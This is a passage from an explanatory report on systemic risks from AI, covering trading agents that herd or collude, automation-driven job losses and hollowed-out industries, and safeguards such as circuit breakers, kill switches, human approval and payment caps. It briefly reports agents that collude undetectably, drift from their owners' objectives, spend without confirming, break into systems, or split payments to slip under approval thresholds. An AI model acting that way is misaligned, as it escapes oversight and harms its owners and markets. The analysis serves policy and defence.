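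There is some evidence of collusion outside simulations, though not from financial markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that profit margins rose where two local rivals had both apparently adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. The researchers had to infer software use from the stations' pricing. Collusion by trading agents might be harder still to establish. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports Hall's warning that agents could collude in ways that escape detection, and competition law usually targets agreements between people.

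### What central banks have concluded

Officials began warning about these risks before they saw signs of them. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said generative AI could cause herding and concentrate risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025). That October, Hall told a British parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk at the time from AI in financial markets. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* adds that regulators would keep watching for herding and for new links between important markets, such as the market for British government bonds. Hall's assessment was consistent with his 2024 speech, which was about trading agents that firms might use later.

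On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on the responsible use of AI. It called for tighter safeguards and described AI agents as a distinct challenge for human oversight, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (30 June 2026) that AI agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from those their owners or the public intended. She said regulators would therefore have to ask whether they could observe and contain the whole system's behaviour, as well as whether each firm used its models properly. Existing rules, she said, "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents",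 and a person could not realistically approve every action. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which design features cause agents to herd. It is also considering whether agents' goals could include public objectives, and whether regulators need a way to stop trading across a market.

Hall returned to the subject in November, saying that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's report later that month discussed recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups. It focused most on cyberattacks and on firms' dependence on the same technology and providers.

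The urgency grew mainly because AI had become more capable. No agent had caused a market crash in the meantime, but Breeden said the pace of progress that spring had surprised officials. She also said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. This fits the British survey from October, which found that few firms used agents to execute trades.

Anand and colleagues cite a much larger estimate, that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. Such trading can include programs with very narrow jobs, such as splitting a large order into small ones, so the figure does not show that AI agents choose most trades. Firms could, however, give agents more authority without first building fast electronic markets, because these already exist.

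### Whether varied AI could steady markets

AI might also make selling spirals rarer. The language models in the fund experiment did not pull their money out of a healthy fund, as human investors have sometimes done. The trading agents simulated by Ross and colleagues made prices more accurate when their information was sound. Even Hall accepted that AI traders might be as diverse as the people they replaced.

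A few independent buyers could greatly reduce the fall in price and the forced sales that follow. In the thin market described earlier, suppose agents with a different view buy £150 million of the first £200 million of shares sold, at the current price. The remaining £50 million lowers the price by 1.5% instead of 6%, and the second round of forced sales falls from £180 million to £45 million.

Hall nevertheless expects AI to make traders more alike. He suggests that human traders differ partly because no one can take in all the available information, so each works from a different part of it. AI models may be able to read nearly all of it. Once firms agree on the best way to build a trading model, they will have little financial reason to pay for a different one. Hall calls this an intuition, and competition could instead push firms to differ, because a firm that copies everyone else's trades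 has difficulty outperforming other firms.

Variety in the models also can't protect a market from identical loan terms. If ten funds use ten different models but their lenders all require them to keep their own money at 20% of their holdings, a 5% fall will force every fund to sell, whatever its model predicts. The market can steady only if some investors have enough cash, or little enough debt, to buy. Regulators can limit borrowing without understanding the models, which makes borrowing a more practical target than the models' similarity.

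### Falling AI shares are a separate risk

AI companies could also cause a financial crisis even if AI agents made no trades. Their share prices depend on large future profits, and investors could decide that those profits will come late or not at all. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised this possibility in November 2026, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*, although he called himself an optimist about the technology. Share prices had recently fallen sharply, but the Bank still considered them "stretched". Milliken and Seers report that the largest builders of AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year. If the companies couldn't repay it, their lenders would lose money.

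The two risks could still combine if a drop in AI shares were the initial 5% fall that forces indebted funds to sell, and trading agents then made that fall larger. Agents could also start a spiral in government bonds or oil while AI companies were doing well. Limits on trading agents would help with either spiral, but they would not enable an unprofitable data centre to repay its loans.

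## How an industry could be hollowed out before it adjusts

An industry would hollow out over years, unlike a selling spiral, which may be over in an afternoon. This could happen even if every AI system involved worked exactly as its owners intended.

Suppose many firms in one town process insurance claims. One finds that AI can handle a routine claim for 70p, compared with £1 for a person, and lowers its prices. Insurers move their business to it, so its rivals have to automate too or lose their customers. At first they may dismiss hardly anyone. They keep their experienced staff for the hard claims but stop hiring school-leavers, who used to learn the job on routine ones. The local college closes its insurance course once its graduates can't find jobs. The industry's recruitment agencies and trainers lose customers and leave. Years later the AI supplier doubles its price, or its model begins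 to misjudge a new kind of claim, and most of the people who could have taken over have retired. The cost per claim had fallen for years, but that measure left out the harm to the college, the suppliers and the town.

Lost wages spread the damage to the rest of the town. Suppose the firms cut 1,000 jobs that paid £30,000 a year, and benefits and new jobs replace half of the lost £30 million. Households then have £15 million a year less. If they would have spent 40% of that locally, the town's businesses lose £6 million a year in sales. If every £60,000 of sales supports one job, another 100 people lose theirs and cut their own spending. The council collects less tax just as more residents need help. Some borrowers miss payments, and lenders become more cautious. House prices fall, so people who want to move away for work may owe more on their mortgage than their home is worth.

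### Why firms automate even if all of them lose

In a simple example, ten equal firms sell mainly to households, including each other's workers. Replacing one worker with AI saves a firm 30. The worker then has less to spend, which costs the ten firms together 50 in lost profit on sales, or 5 each. The firm that replaced the worker gains 25, and each of the other nine loses 5. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves 30 but loses 50 in profit on sales, so each ends up 20 worse off.

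Holding back from automation doesn't protect a firm. When the other nine have each replaced a worker, the tenth loses 45 if it keeps its own worker and 20 if it doesn't. Whatever the others do, each firm therefore does better by automating, even if every manager can foresee the result.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, turn this problem into a formal model. Let s be the saving from replacing a worker, ℓ the loss to all the firms together, and N the number of firms. A firm gains from automating if s is greater than ℓ/N, but the firms as a group gain only if s is greater than ℓ. They are trapped when s lies between the two, which in the example means between 5 and 50. The loss depends on three things:

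ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits replace, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products. The example's loss of 50 would result if the wage were 100, none of the lost income were replaced, and workers spent half their pay on the ten firms' products.

A monopoly would bear the whole loss of 50, so it would keep its workers, whereas two competing firms would each bear 25 and so would automate. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm passes more of the loss to its rivals. More productive AI also makes it worse in the model. Each firm expects to win customers by producing more than its rivals, but these gains cancel out when every firm does the same.

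The trap is milder if some tasks are harder to automate than others. One of the paper's illustrations has seven firms, AI that costs 30% of the wage, and displaced workers who recover 30% of their lost income. The firms automate 65% of tasks, although 35% would bring them the highest profit. They earn more than before anyone automated, but gain only about a quarter of the extra profit they would have made by stopping at 35%.

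An agreement between firms to hold back on replacing workers would be fragile, since each firm would gain by breaking it. A tax on each replaced worker could work. In the ten-firm example, the tax would have to be 45, the loss that one firm's decision causes the other nine.

### When the savings come back

The firms lose as a group only if the loss of 50 stays larger than the saving of 30. If displaced workers soon regain 40% of their old income, the loss falls to 30 and the firms break even. If they regain more, all the firms gain.

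The assumption that workers spend half their pay with the ten firms suits a whole economy better than one industry. Insurance clerks, for example, spend very little on claims processing. If workers spent only 5% of their pay on their own industry's products, the loss would be 5 for each worker replaced, and all ten firms would be 25 better off after automating. Shops, landlords and other industries would bear most of the fall in spending. An industry could therefore hollow out while its owners made good profits.

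The money a firm stops paying in wages still goes to someone. In the example, 70 of each 100 goes to the AI supplier, which pays its own staff, shareholders and builders. The other 30 goes to the firm's owners, or to its customers if the firm cuts its prices. The basic model leaves out what these people spend in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas added spending by owners, the problem shrank but remained in cases like this one, because even if owners spent the whole 30, it would not replace the lost 50. The AI supplier's spending could fill the gap, and a central bank could cut interest rates if total spending fell. A lasting shortage of customers across a whole economy is therefore less likely than the model implies, although a town still suffers if the money is paid out as wages and dividends somewhere else.

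Lower prices can also create work by increasing demand. If AI halves the labour needed to process an insurance claim, the industry keeps its jobs only if the number of claims doubles. Demand can grow that much when a service was too expensive for many people, but insurance claims are unlikely to double because processing them became cheaper.

French firms do not expect to pass on much of their productivity gains from AI through lower prices. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, and that 31% of those users had already seen productivity gains. They also report that, over the next three years, the firms expected larger gains, moderately fewer jobs and no significant fall in their selling prices. Competition may still force prices down. Economists also disagree about how large the gains will be. The models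 of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, produce far lower estimates of AI's productivity gains than those of Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford, as Fortune (2026) reports. If AI replaces workers but saves little, customers and investors will have little extra to spend.

Even growing firms may employ fewer people. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a small labour market in which AI workers cost 70% of the human wage. Firms grew from 250 positions to 312, but AI held 34.5% of the jobs by the end. Unemployment was 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI, with 12.2 fewer people in work on average. When the simulation banned dismissals, 5.0 fewer people still had work, because AI filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. However, 94% of the dismissed workers found another job at some point, so the simulation shows a weaker labour market rather than permanent job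 loss for everyone affected.

### Automated firms that trade with each other

*The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that firms need households to buy what they make. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy in which many firms don't need household customers. Companies in his story buy software that advises managers, then let it run their staff directly, and eventually automate every job up to the chief executive's. Automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, so slower ones lose business to them. Companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

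Critch's production web is hard to stop because it doesn't depend on any one company. If one slows down to protect people, another takes its business. In the end the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Watching profits would give no warning, because they could stay high while households bought a shrinking share of what the economy made. In the layoff trap, by contrast, profits fall as customers run out of money.

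*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to governments and culture. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would lose less by ignoring its citizens, as is already true of some governments with large oil revenues. Automated companies could also spend their profits on lobbying against rules that protect people, so a loss of economic influence could become a loss of political influence even without a sudden takeover or power-seeking AI.

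Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that he saw such an outcome mainly as a failure to align the individual systems. AI that really served its owners, he argued, would warn them that their company was destroying what they needed to live. Critch put more weight on competition, since an owner who acted on the warning might still lose to one who didn't.

People can also keep influence without working. Politicians rarely ignore pensioners, for example, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although its institutions were already strong. Votes and property rights might protect people in an automated economy in the same way, if courts and parliaments kept enforcing them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because they expect those institutions to come under the same pressure. Neither account has been tested yet, because no country has an economy that could run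 without its workers or customers.

### Skills that take years to rebuild

An industry can lose much of its expertise before it can train replacements. Suppose it has 1,000 experts, each of whom trains for eight years and then works for 20. Every year 50 retire and 50 newly trained experts replace them. If firms stop hiring trainees, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for eight years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. Then it falls by 50 a year. Even if firms resume hiring as soon as the decline begins, the first new experts arrive eight years later, when only 600 are left. If firms had resumed hiring after one year, the number would never have fallen below 950.

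Company accounts don't show a shortage of trained successors while it is still cheap to fix. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm that replaces junior staff with AI, and finds that the wage bill falls whether or not the firm still trains enough successors. In the model, without an apprenticeship scheme, the savings visible to a manager were always more than ten times the measurable cost. The manager's decision looks correct in the firm's accounts because they don't record the people it failed to train. The paper builds on work by Caosun and Aral, who show that AI can leave a worker worse off over a whole career if the person deciding how to use it looks less far ahead than the worker does.

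AI might also train beginners faster, or take over the experts' work before they retire. A firm might then never need the skills it had lost, as long as its AI kept working. If the AI failed, the firm would have no other way to do the work.

### What Chinese imports did to American towns

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied what happens to places that lose an industry quickly. They compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, some of which had specialised in goods, such as furniture or toys, that China began to export in large amounts. American demand could have affected both imports and jobs, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's own growth.

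Places more exposed to Chinese imports lost more factory jobs. They also had higher unemployment, lower wages, more people who stopped looking for work, and higher government benefit payments. The imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period.

Economists had expected many workers to move to places with better prospects or find similar jobs nearby, but few did. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that import competition had levelled off by about 2010, yet the most exposed places still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, 2025) followed individual workers. It found that the number of jobs in exposed places recovered after 2010, mainly because young people and immigrants took jobs in services such as health care, education and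 retail, often at low pay. Most of the original factory workers did not share in the recovery.

The comparison with AI has limits. Comparing towns shows which did worse but misses gains across the whole country, such as cheaper goods. Chinese imports hit particular factory towns, while AI also affects office work in large cities, where people have more employers to choose from. AI could also spread faster than the imports did. It could reduce openings in some of the service jobs that helped those towns recover, though nurses and care workers are probably safer than clerks.

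### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on AI and jobs so far concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the American payroll company ADP that covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or help with.

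Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if those jobs had grown as fast as the others. This shortfall of 19% is up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6%. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and less exposed jobs.

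Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where they used it mainly to help with their own work. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI played a part, because remote work or higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and adjusting for education cuts the difference between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. But by late 2022 they had returned to roughly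 their earlier position, and the decline continued for more than three years.

A bigger worry is that the ADP firms may not be typical. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points at the ADP firms but only 2 points in a Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources matched closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was more than 20 points in both. AI may therefore have affected young office workers much more than young people in general.

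*Generative AI*, a French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found a similar pattern in hiring. It combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of firms' AI use. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. That difference of 20.8 points compares with 3.8 for workers over 50. Permanent hires of young software developers and engineers fell by 42%. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the overall drop in exposed jobs at 75,000 permanent contracts over a year.

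The number of young people leaving AI-exposed jobs also fell, so employment did not fall as much as recruitment. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that, among roughly 6,000 firms, the 600 or so that used AI most had no statistically significant drop in total staff compared with the others. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap had opened, so it can't show whether the gap or the AI use came first. Alliancy also cites Danish research that found reorganised work but no detectable average fall in earnings or hours.

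AI can't explain the whole drop in hiring of young people, because hiring also fell in the French occupations least exposed to it. Alliancy reports that higher interest rates, remote work and a post-pandemic slump in the technology sector also held back recruitment. But a weak market for all young workers would not by itself explain why hiring fell so much further in exposed jobs.

### Call centres

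Call centres are probably the industry closest to the early stages of hollowing-out. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak by October 2026. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs is a less likely cause.

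People who left call centres in those countries usually found similar or worse work. Half of those who moved went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, mostly for less pay. Only 10.8% reached technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Revelio Labs points out that call centres had been one of the most reliable ways into formal office work in poorer countries, so the loss may be greatest for people who have yet to get a first job.

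More cuts are likely. Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025, and 31% had made AI-related layoffs among frontline staff or planned to do so by early 2027. But 85% were giving their human agents wider responsibilities.

Employment in the Philippines' call-centre sector has so far grown rather than shrunk, nearly doubling between 2016 and 2025 to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI has made each worker more productive and so increased demand for the service.

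Another explanation is that companies in rich countries are moving the remaining work to cheaper places. Rogelberg (2026) describes this kind of hiring in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Philippine growth and a global decline can happen together if American and European call centres lose more jobs than the Philippines gains. The Philippine figures also stop in 2025, while the global decline was steepest in the latest quarter.

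### Layoffs and national figures

Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite more than 100,000 layoffs of technology workers in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in more than half. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary. The expansion of data centres and energy supply is creating skilled jobs, some of which may pay better than the ones AI replaces. But a dismissed marketing assistant can't easily become an electrician, and construction jobs end when the data centres are finished.

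Counts of AI layoffs could be too high or too low. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), points out that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. But layoff counts leave out jobs that firms never advertise, and the American and French studies suggest that firms have adjusted mostly by hiring less. DG Trésor concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

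Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses from AI in American payroll data up to June 2026. New graduates have fared worse than the workforce as a whole. Their unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy. In a euro-area survey summarised by Banque de France (2026), manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because growing firms can afford to invest in AI, so the survey doesn't prove that AI creates jobs.

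### No industry has hollowed out yet

The evidence does not show that AI has hollowed out any industry. Global call-centre employment has fallen by about 2% a year since its peak. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 2000 and 2010, or roughly 4% a year, and some towns lost theirs much faster. Young people's access to software and other office jobs has fallen more sharply than total employment. This fits the early part of the sequence, when firms stop training successors, but it would also fit an industry that needs fewer people and adjusts without much harm.

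Telling these apart requires measures that change before total employment does:

| Measure | Sign of hollowing-out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hires for each experienced worker who leaves | Stays well below one for several years | AI may let fewer experts do the same work |
| Jobs and pay of people who leave | Most earn less or have no work a year later | People who never got a first job |
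| Specialist courses and suppliers | Close or leave the region | Firms that train their own staff |
| Profits during mass layoffs | Fall at many rival firms at once | Industries whose workers buy little of what they make |
| Local tax receipts and missed loan payments | Worsen after job cuts | Early damage, because savings and severance pay delay the effect |

Junior hiring is probably the most useful of these. In the example with 1,000 experts, it would drop to zero at once, eight years before the number of experts began to fall. Revelio's data on where call-centre workers go next is also useful, because two industries can lose the same number of workers even if most of those leaving one are promoted and most of those leaving the other fall into poverty.

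Falling profits would be the best evidence for the layoff trap itself, because cheaper production normally raises profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for them in customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms. They accept that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to test their model, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly.

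Officials would also need these figures for individual towns. Brookings describes work by Manning and Aguirre on which places and groups could best adapt to job losses from AI. A large city with many kinds of employer can absorb job losses that would ruin a town that depends on one kind. If 5,000 people in such a town lost their jobs, the American unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.003 percentage points.

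## Emergency stops, varied systems and manual fallback

Governments have years to respond to hollowing-out, but a selling spiral or a mistaken attack may leave them only minutes or seconds, so safeguards against these faster failures have to be in place beforehand.

### Market circuit breakers

American exchanges halt trading in all shares when the S&P 500 index falls too far below its previous close. An official guide for investors, *Stock market circuit breakers*, gives the thresholds:

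| Fall in the index | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|
| 7% | Halt trading for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 pm |
| 13% | Halt trading for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 pm |
| 20% | Close for the rest of the day, at any time |

Individual shares have a separate circuit breaker. A share can't trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Such a band would have blocked the trades at a penny in the 2010 Flash Crash.

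The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day because its lowest threshold was then 10%, and the Dow Jones index fell only about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because that threshold applied only until 2:30 pm, two minutes before the large selling program started. The exchanges adopted the current thresholds in 2012.

The index first reached the 7% threshold in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and did so four times in eight trading days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms, gives these details:

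| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each halt promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Every share in the index resumed trading within 15 minutes of the halt ending, and prices then fluctuated less from second to second. The index fell further after every halt, but the fall never reached 13%.

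The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The market did become calmer, but nobody can know what would have happened on those days without a halt, and the Federal Reserve was intervening heavily that month. The exchanges were also judging their own rule.

Staff at the main futures exchange had to stop trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call, which took about a minute each time. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays, which totalled four minutes. The breaker also relied on one company's calculation of the index, so the working group recommended a second, independent calculation.

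A circuit breaker could also speed up the fall it is meant to stop. If traders fear that a halt will trap them, they may sell before the market reaches the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modelled this "magnet effect" and found that volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold. The paper's data supported the model. China's experience in January 2016 also fits it. A rule there paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

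The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect in 2020 because the index settled between the 7% and 13% thresholds, but that doesn't show whether selling sped up as the index approached 7%. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 pauses on two European trading venues and found that trading slowed as prices neared the threshold. Those pauses applied to individual securities, which gives traders less reason to rush than a market-wide halt does, because they can still trade everything else. Hui Chen told MIT Sloan that regulators had designed circuit breakers "based largely on intuition and trial and error". Past experience could be a poor guide to markets with AI traders, because an agent that learned to sell when the index had fallen 6% could do so faster than any person.

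These halts also don't cover every market or every hour. A collapse in government bonds would not trigger them unless shares fell too. Optiver's *5 things you should know*, a trading firm's guide to market-wide breakers, says they don't apply outside regular trading hours, although stock index futures have their own overnight limits. A halt doesn't cancel debts either, so the indebted funds in the earlier example would still have to sell when trading resumed, though the same sales would lower prices less if buyers had returned during the pause.

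### Kill switches

A circuit breaker that responds to share prices can't stop an agent that is emptying bank accounts while the market is calm. A kill switch could, but only if someone recognises that the agent is at fault and has the authority to stop it.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets needed something like a kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Seers of Reuters described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch before regulation was in place (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

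Breeden raised the switch as a question rather than a policy, and she did not say who would operate it. A switch that stopped only AI trading would require exchanges to know which orders came from AI. One that stopped all trading would work much like the existing circuit breaker, except that officials would have to judge whether AI was the cause.

Some members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium objected that a kill switch could disrupt critical services, for example by holding up payments across the financial system. Suppose an AI model checks every payment at a large bank for fraud. If staff switch it off, the bank must either stop all payments or let them through unchecked. A better design would fall back on simple rules, such as letting through small payments to people the customer has paid before and holding the rest for staff to check.

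Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also create a new risk. Suppose an agent buys £50 million of shares and is about to sell £50 million of futures to protect the firm against a fall. If someone stops it before the second trade, a 4% fall in the market costs the firm £2 million. Hurried repairs can go wrong too, as when Knight Capital's staff spread a fault to seven more servers while trying to fix it.

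People may also wait too long to use the switch. If stopping a system costs £1 million and letting a faulty one run costs £20 million, they should stop it once the chance of a fault passes 5%. But 19 of every 20 stops at that level would be false alarms, and an employee who expected blame for them would probably wait for better evidence.

An agent that runs on many platforms in several countries may have no single off switch. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England but gives only his own view, suggests cutting off its access to money instead. Most agents that buy things need a bank or card network, so a few companies could block them. Denton accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency, although they would usually have to exchange it for ordinary money eventually. Blocking payments would do little against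 an agent that doesn't need to buy anything, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### Human approval

When human approval is required, a machine proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. This can prevent a mistaken strike or payment, whereas a kill switch usually limits damage that has already begun. Approval becomes less effective when a person has too many proposals to check or too little time for each.

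More staff can solve the problem of too many proposals. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If a proper check took two hours per target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would require 250 people working eight-hour shifts. An army could supply that many people, but it might choose to spend a few minutes on each target instead.

Adding staff does not give a crew more time to decide. The crew in the earlier missile example had about 43 seconds. A crew can use that time well only if it already has a second source of information and has practised rejecting false alarms.

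Trading leaves even less time for human approval, since taking ten seconds to approve each order would make a high-speed strategy useless. Members of the Bank of England's consortium expected human approval to come under more strain as firms moved agents from back-office work into markets. The Bank reported that, at their June meeting, members suggested making more use of simulated crises to test how agents respond to unexpected data.

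Firms can reduce the workload by requiring approval only for large actions. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day, of which 50 are above £100,000. One person could check those 50 carefully, but a faulty or hijacked agent could split £1 million into 11 smaller payments that nobody would check.

An agent may also fail to ask for confirmation when it is supposed to. Denton describes a Washington Post journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. The bank or card company could prevent this by refusing any payment the customer had not confirmed.

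### Limits set in advance

Some limits work without a quick human reaction because people set them before the system starts. For example, an army could restrict a drone to a square 10 kilometres across for 20 minutes, and allow it to attack only radar transmitters. A bank could limit how much an agent spends in a day, whom it pays and how large a position it builds. Software then blocks any action beyond those limits.

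In defence, built-in shutdown limits may be the only controls left after launch. Nobody could have recalled the Russian drones without antennas used in Ukraine, but their makers could have programmed them to shut down outside a certain area or after a certain time. An area limit fails if the area is badly chosen, if jamming makes the drone miscalculate its position, or if a civilian ship with a radar similar to the target's enters the area.

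A tight limit on automatic firing can be dangerous in a real attack. If a ship's automatic mode can fire only two interceptors before a person must approve more, a false alarm can cause at most two automatic launches. But if ten missiles are approaching, one could sink the ship before anyone approves more interceptors. A commander could loosen the limit in wartime and tighten it near airline routes, but someone would have to remember to change it back.

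Knight Capital's failure shows that a limit can't contain losses if it doesn't block orders. According to the SEC's order, the account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to software that could stop the orders. The positions grew to several billion dollars.

Denton suggests registering the digital wallets that agents control, and capping the number and value of their payments. But a cap on each agent does not limit their combined payments, so 10,000 agents capped at £50,000 a day each can still withdraw £500 million from one bank in a day. A rule that makes a fund sell after a loss can also worsen a selling spiral, whereas a rule that only stops it from buying more shares does not move prices.

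Members of the Bank of England's consortium also stressed the need to keep agents within clearly defined limits, and thought the technical methods for this were increasingly well established. Choosing the right values for those limits may be harder, especially for conditions nobody has yet seen.

### Varied suppliers

Moving work to another supplier after one fails helps a firm only if the two are unlikely to fail together, as the formula for correlated errors implies. A bank with two AI models gains little protection if both run in the same data centre or rely on the same false news report. Bank of England consortium members also warned that firms could suffer related failures even when their underlying models differed.

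According to the Bank of England, an informal survey by consortium members suggested that few alternatives exist for AI models and computing power. Even if a firm has a contract with a second supplier, switching could take weeks unless staff have already connected the firm's systems to it, copied the data and practised the switch.

The remaining suppliers also need enough spare capacity to take on the extra work. Suppose three equal suppliers each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each will need 120% of its capacity, so both may fail. To survive the loss of one, all three would normally have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity. Google's London outage in October 2026 caused this kind of overload when customers' work moved to neighbouring data centres.

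Armed forces can combine different kinds of sensors, such as radar and infrared cameras, because sunlight or jamming that misleads one may not affect the other. This makes repairs and training more expensive. The combination helps only if the crew know what to do when the readings conflict.

### Falling back on people

Manual fallback begins when someone notices that the automated system has failed and tells staff to take over. The sailors on watch aboard the Gettysburg did not know that their equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was failing, so they had no reason to switch to another method. Staff also need recent practice, and records they can reach without the failed system.

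People can rarely do all of a machine's work. Suppose a payment system handles 10,000 payments an hour and staff can process 200. During a six-hour outage, staff would complete 1,200 payments and leave 58,800 waiting, so they should pay wages and hospital suppliers first. If the restored system can handle 12,000 payments an hour while 10,000 new ones arrive, the backlog shrinks by 2,000 an hour and takes more than 29 hours to clear.

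Breeden raised the possibility that one bank could take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack, citing Power Banking, a programme Ukraine launched in 2022, as an example. Customers might then be able to withdraw cash even if their own bank's computers were down. The bank that stepped in would need up-to-date account balances and enough capacity for the extra customers. It would also have to be unaffected by the same attack, which is less likely if both banks run the same software.

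Breeden also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. A separate backup would be faster, but an attack could reach it if the firm copied infected files across. Rebuilding takes longer but is more likely to remove the infection.

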